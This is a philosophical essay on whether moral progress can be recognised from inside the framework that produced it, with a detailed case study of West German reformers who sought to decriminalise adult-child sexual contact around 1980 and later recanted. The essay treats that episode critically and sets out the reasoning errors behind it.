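# Whether moral progress can be recognised from inside the moral framework that produced it

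## How a change of values can be judged by the values it produced

Moral progress is a change for the better in people's moral beliefs, or in the related practices and institutions. The abolition of chattel slavery is the standard example. But some reformers have extended a moral principle in good faith, certain that they were making progress, and later called the extension an error. Some West Germans, for example, applied sexual self-determination to children around 1980 and later said they had been wrong to do so. People who change their values judge the change by their new values, so a change for the worse can look to them exactly like a change for the better. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any way to avoid this circularity.

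### What counts as moral progress

Moral progress was an unfashionable subject for much of the twentieth century, when people saw giving up belief in it as a sign of moral progress. In *Moral progress*, their survey of the field, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) trace the subject's return to the 1980s and 1990s and to philosophers such as Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum. They sort current definitions into two groups. Broad definitions count any morally desirable change as progress, from a father learning to be more patient with his children to a worldwide fall in murder, while narrow definitions count only some desirable changes.

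In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that a change is moral progress in the strict sense only if it improves people's moral capacities or comes about through their use, that is, through moral concepts, arguments and motives. They apply this to homicide, which fell about fiftyfold in Europe over five and a half centuries. If the main causes were states that wanted a monopoly on violence and markets that made it profitable to deal peacefully with strangers, then Europe improved without, at first, making moral progress in the strict sense. The same is true of the edict of 212 CE by which the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to all free men in Roman territory, if all he wanted was more taxes and recruits. Buchanan and Powell also allow a weaker sense, which includes Caracalla's edict but excludes a disease dying out by itself. The weaker sense suits the question of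 recognition better because it leaves open how a good change has to come about, which philosophers dispute.

People can call a single change progress without first ranking whole civilisations. Jamieson (2002) points out in *Is There Progress in Morality?* that someone who knows A is better than B can justifiably call the move from B to A progress, even if they don't know how C compares with either.

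Buchanan and Powell list ten types of moral progress, and four of them cover most of the reforms that people argue about. The best known is the widening of moral concern, in which people who once gave full moral standing only to their own kind extend it to other races and to women, and give some standing to animals. A second type, called "proper demoralization", is the removal of unjustified prohibitions, such as those on lending at interest, interracial marriage and same-sex relations. A third, "proper moralization", is the addition of justified prohibitions, such as those on duelling, footbinding and unwanted sexual advances at work. The fourth is the development of better concepts. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, its victims found it hard to explain to others why what had happened to them was wrong.

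These labels depend on the word "proper". A society that drops a prohibition it should have kept publishes the same pamphlets and feels the same relief as one that drops a prohibition it never needed. Widening the moral circle can also be a mistake. Buchanan and Powell's example is fetishism, in which people credit lifeless objects with human or superhuman powers. This sometimes harms the people and animals who lose out to the objects. Buchanan and Powell think that wrongful exclusion may often do more harm than wrongful inclusion, but they count neither widening nor narrowing as progress in itself.

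Many reforms begin when people apply a moral principle they already accept to people, beings or acts that it did not cover before. Buchanan and Powell read the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams as treating this as the model case of progress. Critics examine an arbitrary limit on a concept such as equality and come to see that equality holds between men and women as well as among men. It is difficult to judge which limits are arbitrary, because some exist for good reason, and a reformer who has come to see a limit as arbitrary has to that extent already changed the outlook he or she would use to judge it.

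### The self-correction problem

A moral framework is the set of principles, concepts and habits of judgement by which a person or society tells right from wrong at a given time. Anyone who calls a change of framework progress claims, as Buchanan and Powell note, both that the change happened and that it made matters morally better. Historians can usually establish the first claim, but the second needs a standard. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, call the stock of moral beliefs, values and principles behind such a verdict its "evaluative base", and they think it almost impossible to find one that everybody would endorse. They suppose that most Dutch people today would agree that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but they doubt that the Dutch of the sixteenth century would agree.

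The self-correction problem is that the change from F0 to F1 may have altered the standard people would need to detect that the change was a mistake. Suppose it was a mistake, and people could have recognised this using some principle P in F0. If P survived the change, people who now hold F1 can still find the mistake. If the change removed P, or weakened it enough, they will find nothing wrong however carefully they look, just as they would if there had been no mistake.

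The problem comes in degrees, because few changes of values replace a whole framework. People can still criticise a change by standards it left intact, such as a horror of cruelty or a respect for evidence.

In his blog post *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky reports readers' objection that calling the acceptance of homosexuality progress is circular, because it judges the past by today's standards and concludes that today is better. He replies that by progress he means only changes that the reader considers progress, perhaps because they come from better knowledge and reasoning, so that ethics has "improved" and not merely "changed". This is the right distinction, but readers have to apply it using their present moral framework, so his reply doesn't remove the circularity.

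The holders of F0 and the holders of F1 could each approve or disapprove of the change, so there are four possible pairs of judgements.

People may approve of a reform under both their old values and their new ones. The reform then followed from what they already believed, and they have not come to regret it, so there is no reason to suspect that it won approval only by changing their values. But both sets of values may share an error. Slaveholders who passed a law to make the slave trade more orderly, for example, might have approved of it both before and after.

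Holders of F0 may disapprove of a change that holders of F1 approve of. Many celebrated reforms fit this pattern, and so does corruption. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines a drug that leads people to make terrible choices that seriously harm them, but keeps them happy with those choices and glad they took it. Someone who understood the drug would refuse it beforehand and praise it afterwards. A society that opposed abolishing slavery and later approved of having done so would fit the same pattern. The disagreement is a sign that the change affected something people cared about, but it can't be used to tell which side was right.

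In cases of regret, holders of F0 approve of the change and holders of F1 do not. The tendency of people to like whatever has shaped them cannot explain the later verdict, which counts in its favour. The verdict shows that the reform failed by the standards people came to hold, possibly because they had seen the results, but it does not show that those standards are better, and people have also lost faith in good reforms. A recantation, meaning a reformer's later public judgement that a reform he or she supported was wrong, is usually more complicated because it involves a third framework. The reformer moved from F0 to F1 and defended the move, then moved to F2 and condemned the first move. Every question one could ask about the first move also applies to the second.

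Last, both the old values and the new ones may disapprove of the change. Perhaps it came through conquest, money or inattention, and the people who live with it have never accepted it. This is about as bad as the record can look, but the change may still be progress. An occupying army might free a country's serfs, for example, even though nearly everyone with a public voice there resented the idea both before and after.

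Each answer comes from someone who holds one of the two frameworks in dispute, so no pair of answers settles the dispute.

### How small approved steps add up

A society can arrive at values it would once have rejected, even without a drug or an army to change them. Suppose that moral outlooks lie on a scale from 0 to 10, and that people approve only of moves of at most 1 from where they stand. A society starts at 0 and moves to 1, then to 2, and so on until it reaches 5. The people who make each move approve of it, and they still approve when they look back one step, since the distance is still 1. But the people at 0 would have rejected a direct move to 5, which is five times the largest move they would accept, so approval of every step does not imply approval of the whole change.

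Nothing in the example makes 5 worse than 0. If the best outlook lies at 5, the society's short steps have improved its values, and a veto by its founders would have prevented that improvement. If the best outlook lies at 0, the society has moved away from it without thinking it was doing anything wrong. Value drift is a change in values that does not track anything that would make the new values better. A drifting society may still end up with good values by luck, as an architect may improve a house by altering the plans at random. Musschenga and Meynen, who give the example of the architect, deny that such an architect has made progress.

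People who judge past values by their own can mistake random drift for progress. The online essay *Whither Moral Progress?* discusses a dialogue in which a character says that if people measure progress only by the difference from their own present state, even a random walk will look to them like inevitable progress. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a society makes 100 moves of size 1 on an endless scale, each up or down on the toss of a coin. Its typical (root-mean-square) distance from its final position is the square root of the number of moves remaining: 10 at the start, 5 after 75 moves and 1 after 99. Historians who judged by the final values would, on average, see their ancestors becoming steadily less mistaken, wherever the society had ended up.

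One safeguard against this drift is to measure each proposal from the starting point instead of the latest position. The society in the first example would then move to 1 and stay there. But the same rule would keep a society whose best outlook lay at 5 from ever getting past 1. If its members made the rule irrevocable, they would be close to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is very unlikely.

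### Whether progress exists and whether anyone can recognise it

People often confuse three questions: whether there is a fact about a change being progress, whether anyone can know that fact after the change, and whether anyone could have known it in advance. Someone might believe that there is such a fact but nobody can know it, or that people can learn from a reform's consequences what nobody could have known when they voted for it. Thomas Nagel, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, thinks the answer to the third question varies from case to case. On his view, anyone able to see that the same reasons apply to oneself and to others could have recognised the reasons against slavery. But people in a feudal society could not have recognised the case for freedom of religion, however well they reasoned, because they lacked the modern ideas of political legitimacy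 and individual autonomy on which it rests.

Under moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or feels, the answer to the first question is yes. The second question remains open, because holders of F0 and F1 can all be realists who are convinced that their own framework is closer to the truth, and the existence of a right answer doesn't give them a way to check. Musschenga and Meynen searched the debate about realism for a usable criterion of progress and found none, because the participants want to explain progress rather than detect it.

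The realist Michael Huemer argues that the worldwide decline of slavery, torture, war and the like is so recent and so consistent in direction that the best explanation is that people have been shedding biases and approaching moral truth. His critics, as Sauer and colleagues report, reply that liberal outlooks spread because they offer safety and make cooperation easier, which would produce the same trend even if there were no moral truth behind it. If the critics are right, a society cannot tell from the trend alone which explanation applies to it. Stokes (2017), in *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress*, sets out another worry for realists, which is how people can be sure that their present moral beliefs are right if past ones turned out to be wrong. Each past error that a realist counts as discovered is a further reason to expect others that nobody has discovered yet.

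The problem remains for those who reject moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes denying objective moral facts from denying moral knowledge, and many philosophers who reject realism still believe in progress. Sauer's later book *Moral Teleology* defends moral progress and argues that realism cannot account for it. But anti-realists need their own account of moral mistakes. Quasi-realists, who take moral judgements to express attitudes but still want to talk of moral truth and error, can say that a judgement is mistaken if it would not survive improvements to a person's outlook. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this works for ordinary errors but fails for fundamental ones, because it commits each person to holding that others can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that he or she cannot. A society whose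 deepest values had drifted would likewise be confident that only others had made fundamental errors.

There are four main views on whether and how people can recognise moral progress. Sceptics hold that later approval of a change is no evidence of progress, because people tend to approve of whatever values they end up with. Defenders of a substantive test say that people should judge a change by its result, using the moral claims they now accept, since they have no others to use. Defenders of a procedural test judge a change by how it came about, including who got a hearing and whether people learned from experience. Defenders of a transition test count a change as progress if the new outlook can explain the errors of the old one better than the old outlook could explain the supposed errors of the new.

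## How West German reformers extended sexual self-determination to children and later called it an error

The West Germans who applied sexual self-determination to children were mostly leftists or liberals. They wanted to legalise sexual contact between adults and children as long as the adult used no force, and saw this as the next step in a reform that had begun well. By the end of the 1980s, most of their political allies had dropped the demand. The case tests the four views well because the reformers argued from a principle many of their critics also accepted.

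The fullest account is the Göttinger Institut für Demokratieforschung's *Die Grünen und die Pädosexualität* (2014). The Greens, an ecological party formed in 1980, commissioned the study in 2013, after their early positions on the subject became a scandal. The legal scholar Monika Frommel, in *Pädosexualität und Sexualpolitik der Parteien* (2014), objects that focusing on one party hides how many other people made the same mistake. Her account is more forgiving than the institute's, but it's useful on the legal background.

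The acts the reformers wanted to permit were child abuse, which does serious harm. Jürgen Lemke, a psychotherapist who had treated victims for more than 20 years, told DW in *Pedophilic past* (2013) that the effects can include psychological disorders, drug abuse and suicide.

### The principle

Until the late 1960s, West German law on sexual offences protected *Sittlichkeit*, roughly public morality. An act between consenting adults could be a crime because it offended the moral order. Section 175 of the criminal code, for example, punished sex between men. From 1965, several prominent law professors argued that the state should stop enforcing morality for its own sake. In 1968 the Deutscher Juristentag, a lawyers' congress with a rather conservative reputation, backed their alternative draft of the code by a large majority.

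Sexual self-determination replaced public morality as the thing worth protecting. On this view, people have a right to decide about their own sexual lives, and the law should punish only those who violate that right. Adult homosexuality is an easy case, since two grown men can each decide for themselves. Parliament revised section 175 accordingly, and from 1973 it covered only sex between a man over 18 and one under 18. The law still treated gay men unequally until 1994, because no such rule existed for heterosexual or lesbian couples. The later apologies for the mistake of extending sexual self-determination to children did not retract the decriminalisation of sex between adult men, which was a separate reform.

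Parliament did not extend the principle to children. A special committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, heard experts on the subject in November 1970, and some of the younger sexologists recommended changes that the Göttinger Institut calls far too radical and libertarian. The governing coalition of Social Democrats and liberals ignored these recommendations, partly because it had a thin majority and feared conservative gains in the state elections. It left section 174, on the abuse of young people in an adult's charge, and section 176, on the sexual abuse of children under 14, essentially unchanged. The idea remained in expert opinion and in party programmes, and West Berlin's youth welfare offices put something like it into practice.

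### The extension to children

The reformers argued that everyone has a right to self-determination, and that children are everyone's equals and have sexual feelings of their own. They concluded that the law should punish an adult for forcing a child, but not for sexual contact itself.

The claim about equality came from education, where anti-authoritarian teachers and writers had revived ideas from earlier in the century. They described children as equals who could determine their own lives, including their sexual lives. Such views reached beyond the fringe. In 1973 the magazine *betrifft:erziehung*, which had more than 30,000 subscribers, printed a prominent defence of paedophilia.

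The Nazi past made the argument more attractive. Students in the late 1960s rediscovered Wilhelm Reich, a pupil of Freud who had argued in the 1930s that sexual repression helped make people receptive to fascism. Stephan Klecha, one of the Göttingen researchers, is quoted in *A Major German Political Party Used to Support Pedophilia* (The New Republic, 2014) as saying that many West Germans believed sexual freedom would prevent authoritarianism. People who believed this saw sexual prohibitions as politically dangerous as well as prudish.

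Some experts also supported the reformers. In 1968 Reinhart Lempp, later a celebrated pioneer of child psychiatry, published his findings on 87 children in a leading law journal. He argued that people assumed psychological damage only because of an inherited taboo, and that the burden on the children came from adults' reactions, such as parents' reproaches and painful questioning in court. In 1970 the Bundestag committee asked its experts how sexual acts affect children up to the age of 14 and how likely lasting damage is. Most answered that, as far as anyone could tell, non-violent acts did not by themselves cause lasting psychological damage.

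Frommel takes her account of that hearing from the sexologist Sophinette Becker, who adds that the experts were apparently not talking about long-lasting abuse, inside or outside the family. Anyone who cited them in defence of paedophile "relationships" was applying their answer to cases they had not discussed. Even the narrower claim had little evidence to support it. The Göttinger Institut concludes that researchers constantly generalised without the reliable data they needed to do so. By the late 1970s, the belief that such contact was mostly harmless was close to dominant among specialists.

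Some of the reformers' evidence was sound. Studies had found that court questioning and their families' horrified reactions hurt children, in some cases apparently more than the original incident had. But this is a reason to question children more gently and to train judges and parents, not to let the adult go unpunished.

Where reformers lacked evidence, they relied largely on distrust of their opponents. Conservatives and clergy had spent decades exaggerating the moral dangers of sex, and reformers thought their opponents were probably exaggerating here too. That inference holds only if the prohibitions in question rest on the same mistake. The Göttinger Institut notes that most of these experts were not quite sure how to judge sexual contact with young people who depended on the adult.

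Helmut Kentler, who held a chair in education at Hanover from 1976, wrote bestselling books and received regular invitations from newspapers. He claimed that sexual relationships between adults and children could even benefit the child if society did not discriminate against such relationships. The sociologist Rüdiger Lautmann wrote of crimes without victims.

From the mid-1970s paedophiles also organised, presenting themselves as another oppressed minority. Their main association, founded in 1978, probably had well under 100 active members, but it found allies in parts of the gay movement. Frommel explains that gay men were campaigning to abolish section 175, and that paedophile activists added a demand to abolish ages of consent. Many gay men hesitated to object because they feared that a society which locked up paedophiles would persecute them next. The law had encouraged people to confuse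 the two groups, since what remained of section 175 rested on the suspicion that gay men were a danger to boys.

Similar movements existed elsewhere. In 1977, well-known French intellectuals signed petitions for looser laws on sex with minors. In Britain, the National Council for Civil Liberties accepted a paedophile organisation as an affiliate in the 1970s. The Dutch movement was especially strong, and two of its leading figures, a Social Democratic politician and a psychologist, supported groups in several other countries.

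### What the parties decided

Campaigners approached the liberal FDP and its youth organisation, the Jungdemokraten, before they approached the Greens. The FDP's parliamentary group gave Kentler a hearing in 1981. In the early 1980s the Jungdemokraten debated a motion that adults should go unpunished if the child took part voluntarily, and sent it back to their branches without a decision. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties association, received a similar motion in 1975 but did not pass it.

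The Göttinger Institut names four convictions that made the early Greens more receptive to the demand. They had inherited from the student movement the belief that sexual liberation would transform society. They saw themselves as the voice of weak groups that nobody else represented, so they let such groups write their own parts of the programme and gave them separate speaking time at congresses. They distrusted the state's power to punish, and some of them considered abolishing prisons. They also had great faith in dissenting science, which they used to dismiss older moral views as outdated. None of these convictions requires anyone to legalise child abuse, as the institute points out, and all four helped the party to establish itself. But a delegate who felt uneasy about the demand would have had to speak against liberation, a minority and several professors, and in favour of the criminal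 law.

In November 1979 a party assembly invited gay groups to write their own section of the first federal programme. Their draft would have limited sections 174 and 176 to punishing force, the threat of force or the abuse of a dependent relationship. A conservative ecological group under Herbert Gruhl, a former Christian Democrat, objected. Before anybody voted, the Hamburg branch of another founding group also objected, arguing correctly that removing the two sections would do nothing for the equality of homosexuals. Statements from numerous sexologists nevertheless persuaded the programme committee, including members who cared little for the other three convictions. Kentler wanted both sections repealed, but he advised the committee that it would be politically sensible not to ask for that much yet.

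The draft reached the assembly in Saarbrücken in March 1980. The delegates, worn out from arguing about abortion, approved it without much controversy. Then Baldur Springmann, who had founded the Greens' forerunner in Schleswig-Holstein, intervened with Gruhl's support, and the assembly withdrew most of what it had decided. Under pressure from delegates active in gay politics, it stopped short of an explicit repeal and called for a discussion in the party, which never led to a decision. Frommel describes a rowdier congress, in Karlsruhe, where shouting activists caught the delegates by surprise. The Göttingen researchers' account, based on archives, is less dramatic and more worrying, because it describes tired people passing the demand with little debate.

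The question was formally open, but many local and state branches copied the demand from the federal programme, often without discussing it. The demand appeared in North Rhine-Westphalia, Berlin, Hamburg, Bremen and Rhineland-Palatinate, and in cities such as Göttingen and Hanover, between 1980 and 1985. Berlin's 1985 programme contradicted itself, since the chapter on gay politics rejected legalisation and recorded it only as a minority opinion, while the chapter on children demanded the complete liberation of children's sexuality.

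The Göttinger Institut found no mention of the subject in the majority of the Greens' state programmes or in the great majority of the local ones it examined. The Greens in Hesse rejected the demand in 1982, as did those in Bavaria in 1982 and 1986. In Baden-Württemberg, they used procedural tricks to keep it out of their programme in 1985. Still, the institute says the decisions that did pass were more than isolated cases.

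The best-known of them came in North Rhine-Westphalia shortly before the state election of 1985. In September 1984 a gay working group proposed deleting sections 174 to 176. The state party set up a committee on "sexuality and domination", and both sides sent the delegates material. After a heated three-hour debate, a majority approved the committee's text by secret ballot. A spokeswoman for the women's working group disagreed with the contents but went along with this because she thought there would otherwise be no discussion. The text stated that "consensual sexual relations" must not be criminalised and that only the "how" was in dispute. Officially it was a working paper and not part of the programme, but even some party members did not understand the distinction. The state party revised the text after a public outcry and after many local branches threatened to stop campaigning.

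A few weeks later the police arrested a Green local politician on suspicion of sexually abusing a small child. The state party disliked punishment so strongly that it did not expel him. It suggested that he leave only after a court had convicted him, and it continued to express understanding for his situation.

### What happened to children

While the parties were debating clauses, adults were abusing children in places where these ideas gave them cover, and in Berlin some of the abusers were Green party members. *Wir schämen uns für dieses Versagen* (Maxwill, 2015) summarises the findings of a commission that the Berlin Greens set up. Two members in particular, one of them with several convictions, abused many boys from the early 1980s on. Most of the boys came from poor families. Members of a party working group called "Jung und Alt" (young and old) abused boys on outings that the group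 organised for them. The party's rule on minorities let this group keep its autonomy and spread its opinions in the party's name, although those opinions could never have won a majority.

Nobody knows how many children these men abused. Thomas Birk, a member of the commission, first spoke of about ten perpetrators and a thousand victims. He then said he had extrapolated from the city's wider paedophile networks and could not attribute every case to the Greens.

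From the late 1960s, Kentler arranged for West Berlin's youth welfare authorities to place boys with foster fathers who had criminal records, some for sexual contact with minors. He argued that such men would make especially loving foster parents (Goldenberg 2020, *Berlin authorities placed children with pedophiles*). A team at the University of Hildesheim examined the placements for the city and published its first report in 2020. DW's *The dark legacy of sexual liberation in Germany* reports that welfare offices placed ten boys and youths with the same man between 1973 and 2003. The city paid him a regular allowance and Kentler supervised him, according to The Independent's *Berlin authorities placed children with paedophile foster parent for 30 years*. The records are too incomplete to establish how many other children suffered in this way.

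*Wie weiter mit der Aufarbeitung?* (Kleinau, 2024) describes the Hildesheim team's second report, from 2024, which extends well beyond Berlin. The researchers sampled 67 of 1,150 personal files, interviewed victims and contemporaries, and reconstructed a network of academics and youth welfare professionals with links to Göttingen, Berlin, Hanover, Tübingen, Lüneburg and Heppenheim. Some members sexually abused children and young people, and the report names Kentler as one of them. Others justified the abuse, tolerated it or arranged the placements. The researchers attribute the network's long survival partly to the reputation of the universities and churches behind it and partly to the failure to listen to victims.

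The most confident of the experts who reassured the Greens in 1980 was an abuser who had already helped to place boys with other abusers. The party had treated him as impartial because it trusted science. Most of the experts who agreed with him probably had no such motive, but delegates could not easily tell which ones did.

### How the reversal came about

Moral argument, testimony from victims and fear of losing votes all helped to end the demand, at different times. They are not equally good evidence that the reformers had been wrong.

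The central argument dates from 1979, a year before the Greens formed, when the American sociologist David Finkelhor argued that children cannot give informed consent and that adults have structural power over them. A child does not understand what the adult is proposing or what it will mean later, and cannot freely refuse someone he or she depends on. Even a child who seems willing therefore cannot consent to sexual contact with an adult. Alice Schwarzer, the best-known feminist writer in the country, and Günter Amendt, a sociologist whose books on sex were very popular on the libertarian left, soon made the point about power in West Germany. Neither wanted the old morality back. Schwarzer said she had no objection to free sexuality as long as it harmed nobody, and Amendt was for as much sexual freedom as possible.

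Psychoanalysts could have found a similar argument much earlier. Sándor Ferenczi, another pupil of Freud, wrote in 1932 that adults respond to a child's wish for tenderness with passion, which is destructive for the child. German publishers reprinted him in the early 1970s, but advocates of the sexual revolution did not take up his argument.

For several years the argument changed few votes, and the Greens in North Rhine-Westphalia passed their working paper five years after Finkelhor wrote. The argument began to prevail when women in the party gained enough power to insist on it. Between 1985 and 1987 their votes often decided which wing won at congresses, and they used this to secure quotas, vetoes and paid posts. Women's groups had already stopped a sympathetic formulation in the Greens' parliamentary group in 1984, and they stopped another in Bremen in 1987. They rejected other groups'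 compromises. They wanted section 175 repealed and the other sections kept, a distinction that the gay movement's allies had blurred.

In the mid-1980s, the women's movement and campaigners against abuse made people look at sexual offences from the victim's side. The Juristentag discussed the situation of crime victims in 1984, and parliament passed a first law to protect them soon afterwards. Experts also changed their tone. Michael Baurmann, a psychologist who worked for the federal police, had warned in 1977 against exaggerating the damage, but ten years later he was writing about how to prevent abuse and protect victims. Eberhard Schorsch, who had said at the 1970 hearing that a healthy child would get over non-violent experiences without lasting harm, later distanced himself from that claim.

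The children in Berlin had to wait much longer to be heard. Frauke Homann, a school social worker in Kreuzberg at the time, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in 2015 about a trial at which supporters of the accused sat among the intimidated boys who were waiting to testify. When Green women in Kreuzberg protested, she says, the party hardly reacted. *The German Experiment That Placed Foster Children with Pedophiles* (Aviv, 2021) reports that one of Kentler's foster children, who goes by Marco, learned who Kentler was from a newspaper article in 2017. He and other survivors then came forward, and Jungle World credits them with most of what the public now knows. Their testimony came too late to cause the party's change of mind, but it showed what "non-violent" contact had been like for the children for whom the reformers had claimed to speak.

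Electoral damage prompted revision fastest. In 1985 the revision took weeks, and the Greens' disastrous result in that state election left them with grave doubts about their unlimited sympathy for minorities. But public anger is poor evidence of a moral mistake. According to the journalist Jan Feddersen, whom Frommel cites, the same public was only beginning to accept gay men in the late 1990s, so it might have punished a good reform just as hard. Party advantage also influenced who was outraged. In 2013 the Christian Democrats in Hesse attacked the Greens fiercely until election day, but dropped their criticism once a coalition with them became possible.

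The gay working groups broke away for mixed reasons. The group in Baden-Württemberg stopped cooperating with the federal working group in the summer of 1986, because that body was open to paedophiles and dealt with little except the law on sexual offences. The party replaced the federal group with a new one. Two of its members, Volker Beck and Günter Dworek, wanted equal rights for homosexuals and saw the old demand as an obstacle to finding allies, though they offered the demand's remaining supporters some vague concessions. In 1989 a federal party committee unanimously rejected the legalisation of sexual contact with children. Worldcrunch dates the break to 1987, when the old working group dissolved, but working groups in Hamburg and Berlin kept to their position after both dates, and the Berlin debate continued until the mid-1990s.

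The party then forgot the episode, which older members repressed and younger ones could hardly imagine. When journalists and researchers brought it up again in 2013, the party's representatives seemed baffled. Jürgen Trittin, one of the party's leaders, admitted that he had been wrong to sign off on a 1981 local programme that contained the demand, and explained it as an oversight. The Greens won 8.4 per cent in that year's federal election, a result that The New Republic blames largely on the scandal. The party's co-leader Simone Peter apologised to victims in November 2014, and in May 2015 Bettina Jarasch, who led the Berlin branch, said that it was ashamed of its institutional failure.

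These apologies are weaker evidence than they may seem. Peter and Jarasch spoke for an institution, and most of the others who expressed regret had tolerated the demand rather than campaigned for it. Michael Vesper, a founding member, said the party should have looked closely at what was happening to the children activists brought to its congresses. The Göttinger Institut found too many curt references to the spirit of the times and too little self-criticism. Not everyone recanted. According to Frommel, Lautmann still held to his doctrine in 2014.

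The inquiries continue. In December 2025 the Berlin Senate, the city's government, answered a parliamentary question in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Das nicht endende „Kentler-Experiment“* (2025). It said that it had funded three research projects on Kentler and planned no more, but that Lower Saxony was paying the Hildesheim researchers to continue their work in that state. A federal law of July 2025 gives a permanent legal basis to the national commission that investigates child sexual abuse and to a council of victims.

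### Where the reasoning went wrong

The reformers mistook the absence of force for consent. Frommel attributes part of this confusion to another dispute of the time. German courts recognised rape only where the attacker had used brute force, and feminists and Greens replied that any sexual act against a person's will was violence. This was a good reply to the courts, but it left people sorting sexual acts into violent and non-violent ones, and paedophile activists readily classed anything a child did not visibly resist as non-violent.

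A child may fail to resist for many reasons, such as fear, affection, obedience or not understanding what is happening. In each case the adult has decided for both of them, which a right to sexual self-determination is supposed to prevent. Frommel makes this point about the 1970 hearing, where the committee asked the experts about lasting damage and they answered that question. In her view the committee should have asked whether children are free from sexual determination by others, so the law would have been right to protect them even if the experts had been right about the damage.

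The argument from equality fails at the same point. Children are the equals of adults in the sense that their interests count for as much, but it doesn't follow that they have an adult's knowledge or power to say no. Reformers who assumed that it did gave children a freedom they could not use, and adults gained from it.

The reformers could have found the error in their own draft of March 1980. The draft would have kept the abuse of a dependent relationship as a crime even where there was no force, so the reformers already accepted that a person can go along with something without being free to refuse it. If a child is always dependent in dealing with an adult, that exception covers every case, and the reform has nothing left to legalise. Without this evidence, one could object that the criticism relies on hindsight, because the reformers also believed that they understood self-determination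 properly, and anyone can rescue a principle by declaring that its bad applications were misunderstandings.

The Göttinger Institut describes how the Greens reinterpreted their four convictions, so they could change sides without giving them up. They came to discuss sexuality in terms of manipulation and power as well as liberation, and to see the criminal law in this area as protecting the weak from the strong. On children, they came to agree with the conservatives they had originally opposed, but for a different reason. Gruhl's group argued from natural law and still tied sex to reproduction, which would make adult homosexuality wrong too, whereas the argument from consent rules out only the abuse.

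Finkelhor and Schwarzer could expose the mistake from within the reformers' new outlook because the reformers still believed in self-determination. If the reformers had also given up the idea that consent requires understanding and the power to refuse, their critics would have had nothing in that outlook to appeal to.

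## The view that later approval shows nothing

The critics who changed West German minds appealed to a principle that the reformers still held. A sceptic about moral progress would point out that the reformers held that principle because of when and where they lived, and that people with a different history would have appealed to something else just as confidently. On this view, people's later approval of a change in their values is no evidence that the change was for the better.

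The view that later approval shows nothing is a claim about evidence, so it differs from moral relativism, the view that moral norms are valid only within a particular context. Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, argues that some relativists can account for progress, even though judgements of progress seem to need a standard from outside any one context. Someone who thinks later approval shows nothing can accept that such a standard exists.

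### The symmetry argument

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) has an imagined sceptic argue that people who accept the mainstream moral views of their time will think those views more correct than earlier ones, since that is more or less what accepting them means. If the same people had grown up with the warrior values of Sparta or the plantation values of Virginia before the Civil War, the sceptic argues, they would think the modern West had gone wrong.

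Sauer (2025) sets out the argument in *Trust the Process* before rejecting it. Someone born in imperial China would have been as convinced that footbinding made sense as people today are that it is torture. So the strength of a conviction can't show which side is right.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose there is an even chance that a reform was progress, and people later approve of 95 per cent of good reforms and 95 per cent of bad ones. Learning that they approve of this one leaves the chance at 50 per cent. If they approve of only 80 per cent of bad reforms, the chance rises to about 54 per cent. Approval therefore shows nothing at all only if the two rates are exactly equal, which is hard to believe, but it shows very little if they are close.

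The argument also assumes that history could have gone differently. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view that some moral revolutions could easily have turned out otherwise. It also cites Robert Baker's view that after a moral revolution the old outlook comes to seem unthinkable. If every successful revolution has this effect, then people's inability to imagine defending slavery shows only that a revolution took place.

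The online essay *Value evolution* goes further. It challenges readers to imagine a society that thinks for a hundred years that the values of several centuries ago were better than its own, yet doesn't readopt them. If this can't happen, a society can't fail the test of approving of its own values. People complain all the time about moral decline, as Schwitzgebel notes, but most of them are complaining that the young fall short of values they themselves still hold, which doesn't meet the challenge.

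Sauer compares the symmetry argument to the worry that one might be a brain in a vat, which casts doubt on physics as much as ethics. The comparison is a little unfair to the sceptic, because the brain in a vat is hypothetical, whereas real planters in Virginia defended slavery in their letters. Sauer also denies that the two sides are symmetrical, because societies that have tried both slavery and its abolition do not ask for slavery back.

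### Why a random path looks like progress

A sceptic still has to explain why moral history seems to have a direction. Schwitzgebel describes a "Random Walk Theory", in which a society's values consist of its positions on 26 scales, each running from −1 to +1. One scale might be racial equality, which one society values at +0.8 and another at −0.3. The positions shift at random over time, and people endorse whatever positions their society has reached.

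Moral change can be a random walk even if determined reformers campaigned for every step, as long as being right made them no more likely to succeed. Baker reserves "drift" for changes that nobody campaigned for.

The square-root rule mentioned earlier explains why such a path looks like progress, and it is easy to derive. Take a single scale, and let each step be +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the other steps were. The difference between today's values and those of n steps ago is the sum of the steps since then:

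D = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Squaring this sum gives the squares of the n steps, which each equal 1 and so add up to n. It also gives products of two different steps, such as s₁s₂, which are +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so they average zero. The average of D² is therefore n, and the typical distance is √n, which is smaller for more recent points in the past.

People who lived a hundred steps ago would see the same history as a decline, because each later generation's values would typically be further from theirs.

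A single society looking at a single scale may not see the pattern. After 100 steps there is about an 8 per cent chance that its values are exactly where they began, in which case its distant ancestors would seem to have been right. But people compare themselves with the past on many scales, and across these the accidents largely cancel out, so the illusion is more regular for a whole moral outlook than for one belief.

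The calculation assumes that the scale has no ends, that steps are independent and that steps in both directions are equally likely. The first assumption is false of Schwitzgebel's own scales. On a scale with ends, moral distance from the present eventually stops growing as one looks further back, so people from all very remote periods look about equally wrong. A limit on one side can also produce a real trend. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen recalls Stephen Jay Gould's comparison of evolution to a drunkard's walk. Complexity cannot fall below zero, so random changes could make life more complex without anything driving the increase. Likewise, a society that began by caring about almost nobody could widen its concern by chance, because it had so little room to narrow it.

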